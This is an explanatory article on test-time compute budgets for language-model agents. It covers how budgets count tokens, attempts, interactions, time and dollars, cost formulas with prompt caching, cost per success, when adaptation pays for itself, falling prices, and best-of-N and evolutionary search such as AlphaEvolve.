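# Test-time compute budgets for language-model agents: what it costs to learn a task while doing it, and when the number of interactions matters

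## What is a test-time compute budget, and what does it count?

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses after training, while it works on a particular task. A test-time compute budget is a limit, set in advance, on how many tokens, attempts, interactions, hours or dollars the model can use for that work. The limit matters most when training has not prepared the model for the task, because the model then has to use part of the same budget to learn the task while doing it.

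### An agent in an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of AI systems made up of small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning, but people work this out without much trouble. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes trying each game on ten members of the public and considering only those games that at least two of them finished without having seen them before.

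The player can be a language model, a program that continues text. It reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Training adjusts the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that determine how likely each next token is. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything the model is to know about this particular game must be in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five low-cost models with context windows of about 131,000 to a million tokens.

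A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a harness, the software around it, carries out the moves it writes and returns the results so that it can choose again. An interaction is one move and the game's response. The harness also determines what the model sees, which tools it has and where it can keep notes. These can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a small program. The harness replays every recorded move through the program to find wrong predictions, then searches for a plan inside the program before making another move in the real game. On the 25 public games, the model Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in this one, on a scale that rewards finishing in few moves. The public games are easier than the private ones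 that the foundation uses for official scores, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the 99.2%.

### Five things a budget can limit

Most published limits are on tokens, but they differ in which tokens they count. Yang and colleagues count only the tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, and allow 131,072 for a mathematics or programming problem and 393,216 for an agent's whole episode. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) also counts the tokens the model reads, and allows between 5 and 30 million on its main benchmarks. The two ways of counting give very different totals for an agent, because it rereads its own history at every turn.

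A limit on attempts caps the number of complete tries, each running from prompt to scored result. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a model scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when allowed 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The higher limit let the model submit more tries to the verifier, the judge that scores each one.

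A budget can also count interactions, separately from other quantities. The ARC Prize Foundation counts only moves that affect the game, so reasoning, tool calls, retries inside the model and searches inside a program the agent wrote don't count. In its official runs, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the typical human number of moves on a level. For an agent that searches the web, the natural unit is a search or a page visit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) capped these instead of tokens because they limit what the agent can find out, and because it is often impractical to set an accurate token limit for a many-step task in advance. They also distinguish the budget from what the agent actually used. An agent allowed 100 searches per question stopped after about 14 on average. Training can improve how well agents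 fit their work to a stated limit. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Kirchhof (2026) trained small models to do this, with a separate model for each kind of resource.

The best method under a time limit can differ from the best method under a token limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one long chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently on mathematics problems than a vote among several chains. But the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster, because its chains run in parallel. In games, a time limit allows fast agents far more moves than slow ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the final runs on an early version of the benchmark had eight hours for three games at up to ten moves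 a second, or up to 96,000 moves per game if the time is split evenly. An agent that thinks for a minute before each move would make only 160 per game.

A budget in dollars can combine different kinds of expense. Yang and colleagues charge for every model call, including calls that only choose between answers, and Liu, Wang and colleagues add the price of each search. But a dollar budget gives almost no indication of how many interactions an agent will have. Suppose two agents have $50 each for the same game and run on Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices in Yang and colleagues' study, $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The first agent writes and tests a theory at length before every move. The second looks at the screen, writes a couple of sentences and presses a key, so it can make more moves for the same money.

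| | Deliberate agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per move | 125,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens written per move | 100,000 | 250 |
| Cost per move | $2.50 | $0.025 |
| Moves for $50 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Total tokens | 4.5 million | 10.5 million |

The two agents cost the same to run, but their token counts differ by a factor of about two and their interaction counts by a factor of a hundred. The difference in interactions hardly matters in a simulated game, but if every move were a laboratory experiment or a message to a customer, only the first agent would be usable.

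These particular agents are invented, but gaps of this size do occur. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that worked through its list of things to learn in about 32 moves, where another system reportedly needed 1,600 to 3,000. A low interaction count is useful only if what the agent learns is correct, and that version of Sensi won no levels. It had misread changes on the screen, built a consistent but false account of the game from those misreadings, and graded its own understanding as good.

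### Three ways of adapting to a task

An agent that has failed once at the game can use more computation in three ways, which Arjmandi sets side by side.

An agent can search with a frozen model, meaning its weights do not change during the task. The simplest form is best-of-N, which draws N independent attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. No information carries over between attempts unless the harness saves an earlier solution and starts the new attempt from it.

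The agent can learn in context. Its weights stay fixed here too, but it writes down what it finds ("the third key rotates the piece") and the harness puts the note into the next prompt. The note is text, or in Schema's case a program, and a person can read and correct it.

The agent can also train its weights on the task itself, which researchers call test-time training. Its own attempts become training data, and the altered model carries over to later attempts. TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single research problem, works this way. Test-time training became known through an earlier, non-interactive version of the ARC test. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that it reached 53.5% on the private problems in the 2024 competition.

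Two of these terms are used in more than one way. Arjmandi uses "test-time compute" only for the frozen model, whereas the wider usage covers all three, since all three use computation after the original training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, use "test-time training" for a network component whose internal memory is a small model that is trained as the component reads a text. This component is designed to handle long texts, not to practise a task and keep the result.

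### How test-time compute became a subject

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation. They sorted competition mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries, and looked for the best method at each level. Revising one answer repeatedly tended to work best on easier problems, while harder ones needed new attempts from scratch or a search over partial solutions. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-N, the older method of sampling many answers and picking one, with about a quarter of the computation. On problems that the small model sometimes solved anyway, extra computation could raise its performance above that of a model 14 times larger, but it helped very little on the hardest problems. These comparisons favored the method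 because they left out the computation used to establish difficulty.

OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, a month after that paper. Reinforcement learning had trained the model itself to reason at length before answering. Accuracy rose with the amount of this training and, separately, with the time spent thinking on each problem. The older methods of voting and scoring raised accuracy further. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scorer picked from 1,000. DeepSeek published a method for training such models about four months later. By July 2026, as Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models offered five or six effort settings each, making the budget an ordinary user setting.

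The amounts have since grown enormously. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its July 2026 *More compute, more capability* gave a rule of thumb for software and cybersecurity work: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the best models went from completing two-hour cybersecurity tasks 80% of the time to completing fourteen-hour tasks at the same rate, with both lengths being rough estimates. A score is thus hard to interpret without its token budget. More tokens don't help on every task, though. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit.

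Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers a partial explanation of the growth. Early reasoning models such as o1 probably improved with extra thinking only up to the largest amount they had used on any one task in training. Some newer models keep improving well past that amount, a change Tillman dates to roughly the last twelve months. This is an inference, because outsiders do not know how much computation the laboratories use per task in training, but it fits AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do.

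### Why an agent's budget is different

A model answering an exam question has only the information it started with, but an agent can get more by acting. It can try a key to find out what it does, which it couldn't learn by thinking longer. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer thinking rearranges what the agent already knows, while another step in the environment can add to it. In the paper's experiment, a small model attempted 62 web tasks and was told to look again and carry on whenever it declared itself finished. Its success rate rose from about 24% to at least 28%. Spending similar amounts of computation on longer thinking, or on voting over each step, gained less than three points. The difference amounts to very few successes on 62 tasks, so the argument is stronger than the measurement.

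Once an agent has tried an action, more computation can save it many further actions. In one level of the game LS20, Zeng and colleagues' agent took 233 moves when it had to work out its routes by hand and 65 when it could search for them in its program. The program predicted the game correctly in both cases.

Best-of-N also assumes that a bad attempt can be discarded, as a wrong proof can, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Yang and colleagues faced this problem in office-style workflows, where an agent's changes persist, so they had the model draft several plans and carry out only the one it chose. With two plans, the strongest of their low-cost models went from 48.7% to 51.2%, a gain of four tasks in 160 that could easily be chance, since each condition was run only once. McFadyen and colleagues found the same tendency when they split a token budget among parallel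 attempts, which helped most on plain questions and least on tasks with a persistent environment.

Tools also take time. A test suite may run for ten minutes and return one line, using almost no tokens. Some agent benchmarks therefore set their limits in hours or turns. To put these limits on a common scale, McFadyen and colleagues had to measure how many tokens their own agents had used when the published limit would have stopped them.

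The growing context makes the largest difference in token volume. A simple harness sends the model the full record of the session at every turn, so the model rereads the first move at each later one. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 55,000 tokens in total over ten turns and about five million over a hundred. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites reports of agents in commercial use that read about 100 tokens for every one they write. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) puts the average token use of agents on programming tasks at 3,500 times that of a single-round reasoning problem. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, though the record stays just as long.

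The record of a session eventually outgrows the context window, and the harness has to compact it, usually by having the model replace older turns with a summary, which loses details. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) followed four commercial agents through sessions of up to 100 million tokens on open-ended programming and research problems, and compared their progress with that of independent fresh starts. The best of ten times as many fresh starts beats the best of the smaller set with odds of ten to one, so fresh starts improve at a known rate. Several of the agents improved faster than this at first, but none did after the first few compactions. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than fresh starts, so additional tokens helped less when used to continue the session than when used to start again. In one of the programming contests, the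 best human entrants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

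## How is the cost of one task worked out, and when is it earned back?

An agent sends its model a new request at every turn, and the provider charges for each request separately. OpenAI works out the charge from three token counts, each with its own price: new input, cached input (text the model has processed recently) and output, which includes the model's reasoning. A higher effort setting leaves these prices unchanged and affects the bill only through the number of tokens. The cost of a whole run also includes fees for tools and the cost of running the verifier:

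cost of a run = (new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price) + tool fees + verifier's computing

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens for two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models at these prices in November 2026. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for a model that was on sale by that month, and from Anthropic's *Pricing*, a slightly older list.

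| Model | New input | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |

Text has to enter the cache before a model can reread it cheaply, and both providers charge 1.25 times the normal input price for this. (The figure for Fable 5.2 assumes that Anthropic's usual surcharge applies.)

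Buyers can also pay for speed or get a discount for waiting. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price, and OpenAI's fastest service currently triples it. Anthropic halves the price of work sent in batches, and OpenAI takes 40% off some requests if the customer accepts an answer within eight hours. The discounts suit best-of-N on a single question, where the buyer can send all the attempts at once. An agent has to see each reply before its next move, so 100 turns at up to eight hours each could take 33 days.

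### Tools and verifiers

Both providers charge $10 per thousand web searches, or one cent each, and bill the returned text as input. That text usually costs more than the search. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which cost 2.5 cents to put into GPT-6.2 Astra's cache. If the page then stays in the record for 50 more turns, rereading it costs another five cents.

The programs an agent runs use machine time. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour for a hosted agent session, on top of the charge for tokens. OpenAI rents containers, which are small isolated computers where an agent can run code. They cost between $0.03 and $1.92 per 20 minutes, depending on memory.

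If the verifier is also a program, its cost depends on how long and how often it runs. At OpenAI's prices, a ten-minute test suite costs about six cents in a container with four gigabytes of memory and 96 cents in one with 64. Running the suite 100 times would therefore cost about $6 or $96. A second model acting as judge is often cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol could read a 20,000-token transcript and write a 1,000-token verdict for five cents. Verifiers that need a laboratory or a person's time can cost far more.

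### How input grows with the number of turns

The largest count in a long run is usually input, because the model rereads its record at every turn. Suppose the starting prompt has b tokens and each turn adds g tokens to the record. The model reads b tokens on the first turn, b + g on the second, b + 2g on the third, and b + (T − 1)g on turn T. Adding these up gives

total input = Tb + gT(T − 1)/2

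The second part grows with the square of the number of turns. If the starting prompt is 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, the model reads 250,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.7 million tokens over 50 turns. Over 100 turns, it reads 500,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.4 million, nearly four times as many, although the last prompt is only 203,000 tokens long.

Suppose also that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each turn, and the environment returns the rest. Over the 50-turn run, the model then reads 108 tokens for every token it writes, close to the 100-to-one ratio reported for agents in commercial use.

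The formula also shows how many tokens a harness can save by shortening the record. Two separate runs of 50 turns read a total of 5.4 million tokens, about half as many as one run of 100 turns. If the harness instead continues a single run after replacing the first 50 turns with a 3,000-token summary, the total is about 5.7 million, including the extra pass over the record to write the summary. This saving has to be weighed against the details the summary loses. The harness can also cut long tool outputs. If each turn then adds 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the 100-turn run reads 5.45 million.

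### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching stores the processed form of a prompt's unchanged beginning. In the example, everything in each prompt except the newest 2,000 tokens is already in the cache. Over 100 turns, 203,000 tokens are written to the cache once at the higher price, and the other 10.2 million are read from it at the lower price. The table gives the token cost of the two runs at the prices above.

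| Model | 50 turns, no caching | 50 turns, caching | 100 turns, no caching | 100 turns, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $22.60 | $3.07 | $85.20 | $8.11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $5.65 | $0.77 | $21.30 | $2.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $22.60 | $2.55 | $85.20 | $6.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $11.30 | $1.53 | $42.60 | $4.05 |

Caching makes the 100-turn run 10 to 14 times cheaper. Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same prices for new input and output, but the run costs a third more on Astra because its cached input costs twice as much.

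The cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of turns, but from a much lower start. On Astra, the new material in each turn costs about four cents, half for writing to the cache and half for output. Rereading the record costs more than the new material from about turn 50 on Astra and about turn 100 on Fable 5.2.

The price of cached input can therefore matter more to an agent than the prices that providers advertise. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's prices are 20% lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and that the price of cached input fell from $1.00 to $0.40. The 100-turn run would have cost $15.23 on the older model, so its cost fell by 47%.

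These savings require the cache to last until the next turn. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. Suppose an agent on Opus 5.5 runs a ten-minute test suite at every turn. The cache expires before the tests finish, so the whole record has to be written to it again each turn, and the 100-turn run costs $53, more than without caching. Writing to Anthropic's one-hour cache costs twice the input price, but the run then costs about $4.70 if each use renews the hour. OpenAI sells caches of 30 minutes and 12 hours. A harness can also lose the cache by editing the record. If it keeps the agent's notes at the top of the prompt and updates them every turn, the beginning of the prompt keeps changing, and everything after the notes is charged at full price again.

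Caching matters less when the model writes a lot relative to what it reads. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour programming session with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output, caching lowers the total cost only from about 71 cents to 53. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives the cost of running that model through nine benchmarks, some for agents and others made up of exam questions. Output was also the larger expense there, since the model wrote 42 million tokens at $50 per million, or $2,100 of the $3,013 total.

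### Cost per success

Failed attempts also cost money, so the useful measure is the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If a quarter of attempts succeed, a success takes four attempts on average and costs four times as much as one attempt.

The 100-turn run costs $2.03 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $8.11 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra has to succeed about four times as often to match Sol's cost per success. If Sol solves 10% of tasks of a given kind and Astra solves 60%, a success costs about $20 on Sol and $13.50 on Astra, so Astra is cheaper. If Sol solved 20% instead, its cost per success would fall to about $10, making Sol cheaper.

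The cost of checking changes this comparison, because every attempt needs a check whether it succeeds or not. Suppose an engineer's review adds $5 to each attempt on either model. A success now costs $35 on Sol, which succeeds 20% of the time, and $22 on Astra, which succeeds 60% of the time. The added cost favours Astra because it needs fewer attempts, and so fewer reviews, per success.

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. This is often untrue across a group of tasks. A success rate of 60% can mean that the model solves each task six times in ten, or that it always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four. In the second case, retrying the other four adds cost without ever solving them, so an agent needs a rule for when to stop. Even when the assumption holds, the number of attempts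 needed varies widely around the average. At a success rate of 10%, about one task in eight is still unsolved after 20 attempts.

Tests of real models also show that the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming tasks it used about a third as many tokens, so a task cost about the same, and it scored two points higher. On the company's Intelligence Index, a broader set of tests, Astra generated only about 10% fewer tokens, and a task cost 75% more than with Sol for the same score. Which model is better value therefore depends on the kind of task.

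### When an adaptation pays for itself

So far every task has paid for itself alone. But an agent can also spend money once on learning a kind of task, by exploring it and keeping notes or by training its weights, and then do later tasks of that kind more cheaply. Call the one-off cost F, the cost per task before the adaptation c0 and the cost afterwards c1. After n tasks the total is n × c0 without the adaptation and F + n × c1 with it. The two are equal when

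n = F / (c0 − c1)

If the adaptation costs $500 and saves 50 cents per task, it pays for itself after 1,000 tasks. If it saves $5 per task, 100 are enough.

The caches above are a small example of this calculation. Writing a text to Anthropic's one-hour cache adds 100% to the normal input price, and for most of its models each later reading saves 90% of that price. Breaking even takes 1/0.9, or about 1.1, later readings, so the cache pays for itself on the second. The five-minute cache adds 25% and pays for itself on the first.

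The cost of writing notes can be recovered almost as quickly. Suppose an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra makes three exploratory runs of 100 turns, for about $24, and writes 2,000 tokens of notes that let it finish later tasks in 50 turns instead of 100. Each later task then costs $3.07 instead of $8.11, plus about six cents to include the notes in every prompt. This saves nearly $5 per task, so the savings cover the cost of exploration by the fifth task.

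An adaptation may also raise the success rate without making attempts cheaper. In that case, c0 and c1 should be costs per success. If an attempt costs $1 and training raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, the cost per success falls from $2.50 to $1.25, and $500 of training is earned back after 400 successes. F should also include the cost of failed adaptations. If only half of training runs produce a usable model, each usable model costs, on average, as much as two runs.

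The formula also assumes that the adapted model will remain available long enough. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service (further training of a finished model on a customer's own data) to new users, and will run customers' existing fine-tuned models only until it retires the base models. Someone who wants to train weights today therefore has to use another provider or a model whose weights are public. Notes avoid this problem because a person can give the same text to a different model, although the new model may not benefit as much from it.

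### When one good solution is all that matters

Some tasks need solving only once. A better antenna design or a faster version of a heavily used program stays useful after the run that found it, and nobody needs the adapted model again. The break-even count does not apply to these tasks because there are no later runs to make cheaper. TTT-Discover's training run, which costs about $500, is for a task of this kind.

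The decision depends instead on the chance of success and the value of the result. A run that costs F and has a probability q of finding a solution worth V is worth making when q × V is greater than F. Suppose a $500 run has one chance in twenty of finding a program that saves a company $50,000 in computing. The expected value is $2,500, so the run is worth making even though it will probably find nothing. At that success rate, a solution costs $10,000 on average and is worth $50,000. The run should also have a higher expected value than other ways of spending the same $500. If plain best-of-N had one chance in ten of finding such a program for that money, it would be the better choice.

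When prices are falling, another option is to wait. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000. At the fastest rate of decline the group considers, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Paying the full price immediately makes sense only if having the result a year earlier is worth at least $45,000.

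### How fast prices fall, and whether bills fall too

More recent measurements show an even faster decline. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess over the last three years. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost an estimated $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

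How fast costs fall depends on the benchmark and on how new the level of performance is. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold per year on the game-like puzzles and 16- to 19-fold per year on mathematics. The price of a given level of performance drops by about 66% per quarter just after that level is first reached, and by 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Luna's price history fits this explanation. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the model about 80% cheaper in July 2026, three weeks after launch, while cheaper Chinese models were adding to the pressure on its prices.

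Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the expected cost of a correct answer, the cost per success defined above, fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems but only about threefold per year on a harder set. The 13-fold figure is best treated as an average over quite different tasks, none of which involves a long agent run.

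Token prices are only part of what a completed agent task costs, which is a further reason for caution. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira objected that the cost of retries, checks and human approval would probably fall much more slowly. In the earlier example, with a $5 review and a success rate of 60%, a success on GPT-6.2 Astra costs $22. If the tokens became 13 times cheaper and nothing else changed, it would still cost more than $9.

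Agents also use more tokens than they did, but the cost per task has still fallen quickly for mid-priced models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives the average cost per task on one version of the Intelligence Index, with each model at its highest effort setting. The average fell from $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, to $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol and then $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

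The cost fell from $1.05 to $0.72 even though the prices of new input and output stayed the same and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 10 to 30% more tokens than the model it replaced. The saving must therefore have come from the tokens it read. OpenAI had halved the price of cached input, which alone would cut the cost of the 100-turn run above by a third. The model may also have read fewer tokens.

The decline continued in November, when Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. But on the company's index for programming agents, GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about code.

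The trend is much less clear for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra cost 75% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol for the same score on the general index. When Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis found that the cut only partly made up for the model's heavier use of tokens. Later that month, Artificial Analysis measured its highest output per task yet on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Earlier, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* had reported that Opus 4.6 wrote about twice as many tokens as Opus 4.5 on the full set of tests. So the cost of a fixed level of performance is falling fast, but someone who always buys the strongest model at its highest setting may see no saving. Users also move on to longer tasks. AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 to 50 million, which would cancel a 13-fold fall in prices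 if agents used all of it.

Costs per task can be compared only within one version of a benchmark. When GPT-6 Astra launched, it cost $1.67 per task on the version of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis was then using. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis was using a different version, on which the model cost $3.26 per task, although its token prices had not changed.

Falling prices also make it harder to recover the cost of an adaptation, because it saves less on each later task. Suppose the $500 adaptation saves 50 cents per task today, and that saving shrinks 13-fold per year along with prices. All future savings then total only about 39% of what a year's tasks would save at today's prices, so someone who does fewer than about 2,600 of these tasks per year will never recover the $500. If prices instead fall 4.7-fold per year, the rate for performance levels that are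 two years old, the threshold is about 1,550 tasks per year.

The adaptation does even worse if it keeps its owner on an older model while everyone else switches to cheaper ones. Say a task costs $1 without the adaptation and 50 cents with it, and the price of running the adapted model never changes. If the cost without the adaptation falls 13-fold a year, it also reaches 50 cents after a little over three months. To recover the $500 before then, the owner would have to do about 2,300 tasks.

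## How far does searching with a frozen model get?

Best-of-N, the simplest way to search with a frozen model, sends the model the same prompt N times and keeps the attempt that the verifier scores highest. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.

If the verifier only passes or fails an attempt, the chance of success is easy to work out. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

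1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.001, a success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but 1,000 attempts produce at least one success only 63% of the time. A 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 attempts, and a 99% chance takes about 4,600. For any small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. The 50-turn agent run in the previous section costs $0.77 on GPT-6.2 Sol, so 3,000 such runs would cost about $2,300.

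### Many attempts on many tasks

The value of p varies from task to task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the results of repeated attempts. One of their tests was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems that users reported in software projects. An agent running on the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

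If every problem had the same 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 250 would have solved practically all. The real figures rose more slowly because the early attempts solved the easy problems and left the hard ones. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation.

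The 56% counts a problem as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own grading tests. Someone fixing a new bug has no such tests and must choose among the attempts some other way. Brown and colleagues found that this choice can be hard on mathematics problems. As the number of attempts grew from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but choosing by majority vote or with a learned scorer raised the share answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

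The price comparison has changed too. In 2024, five attempts with DeepSeek's model solved more of the software problems than one attempt with GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on 60 mathematics problems. The cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote three answers to each problem and then judged them itself. It got 52 right at 17.6 cents per problem, while Claude Opus 5.5, answering each problem once, got 57 right at 10.3 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, Flash cost 8.8 cents per problem, slightly less than Opus. On programming problems, Flash solved 99 out of 100 with one attempt each, so more attempts could have solved at most one more.

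### Why the best score rises ever more slowly

Some verifiers return a number, such as the running time of a program. Best-of-N can then keep improving after the first valid answer, but improvements become rare. Among N independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one beats all the others with probability 1/N. The expected number of records, meaning attempts that beat all earlier ones and counting the first, is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. This is about 7.5 for 1,000 attempts and 9.8 for 10,000, so the additional 9,000 attempts bring only about 2.3 improvements on average.

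The improvements usually get smaller as well. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. The best score rises faster if the model occasionally produces an exceptionally good attempt, and it stops rising once an attempt reaches the highest possible score.

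### Building on earlier attempts

State reuse avoids some of this slowdown by starting new attempts from earlier solutions. Suppose a good program needs three ideas in sequence, and an attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the next one. An attempt from scratch has to find all three, which happens once in a million attempts on average. If the harness saves each improved program and starts new attempts from it, each idea takes 100 attempts on average and the whole program takes 300. This works only if the score rises after each idea, because otherwise the harness can't detect partial progress.

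*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TTT-Discover, distinguishes two ways of searching with a frozen model. In plain state reuse, the harness stores past solutions with their scores and gives the model one of them to improve. It usually picks a high-scoring solution, but sometimes a weaker one that may lead to better solutions. In evolutionary search, the prompt also includes information from other past attempts, such as their reasoning or intermediate results.

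Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known evolutionary system. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the user provides a starting program and a function that scores programs. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt. In an example about image recognition, the prompt shows an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%, and asks for a new idea.
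3. The model writes changes to the parent program.
4. The scoring function runs the new program, and the system stores the result in the database.

AlphaEvolve draws on two older methods to keep its database of programs varied. One keeps the best program of each kind. The other divides the programs into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the other programs.

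OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve is a similar system from Sakana AI, designed to need fewer attempts. All three have been used on the same geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

| System | Task | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | More than 50 mathematics problems, including the circles | Thousands | Matched the best known result on about 75%, improved it on about 20%; 2.635 on the circles |
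| OpenEvolve | 26 circles | About 460 | 2.634 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 26 circles | 150 | Slightly better than AlphaEvolve |
| ShinkaEvolve | Ten programming contests, starting from good solutions | 50 per contest | Scores about 2.3% higher on average |
| ShinkaEvolve | Designing an agent for competition mathematics | 75 | Beat majority voting in the developers' tests |
| ShinkaEvolve | A training rule for a type of language model | 30 | Consistently better than a widely used rule |

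AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for the previous 56 years. It reached the program behind its matrix results through 15 successive changes, which an independent attempt would have had to make all at once.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give an exact rule for choosing the parent. Each program gets a weight, and its chance of selection is its share of the total:

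weight = s × 1/(1 + number of offspring)

Here, s lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's score relative to the median. A program with no offspring is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with the same score and nine offspring. To avoid running near-copies, the system also compares new code with the programs it already has. If the new code is nearly identical to one of them, a second model judges whether the difference matters.

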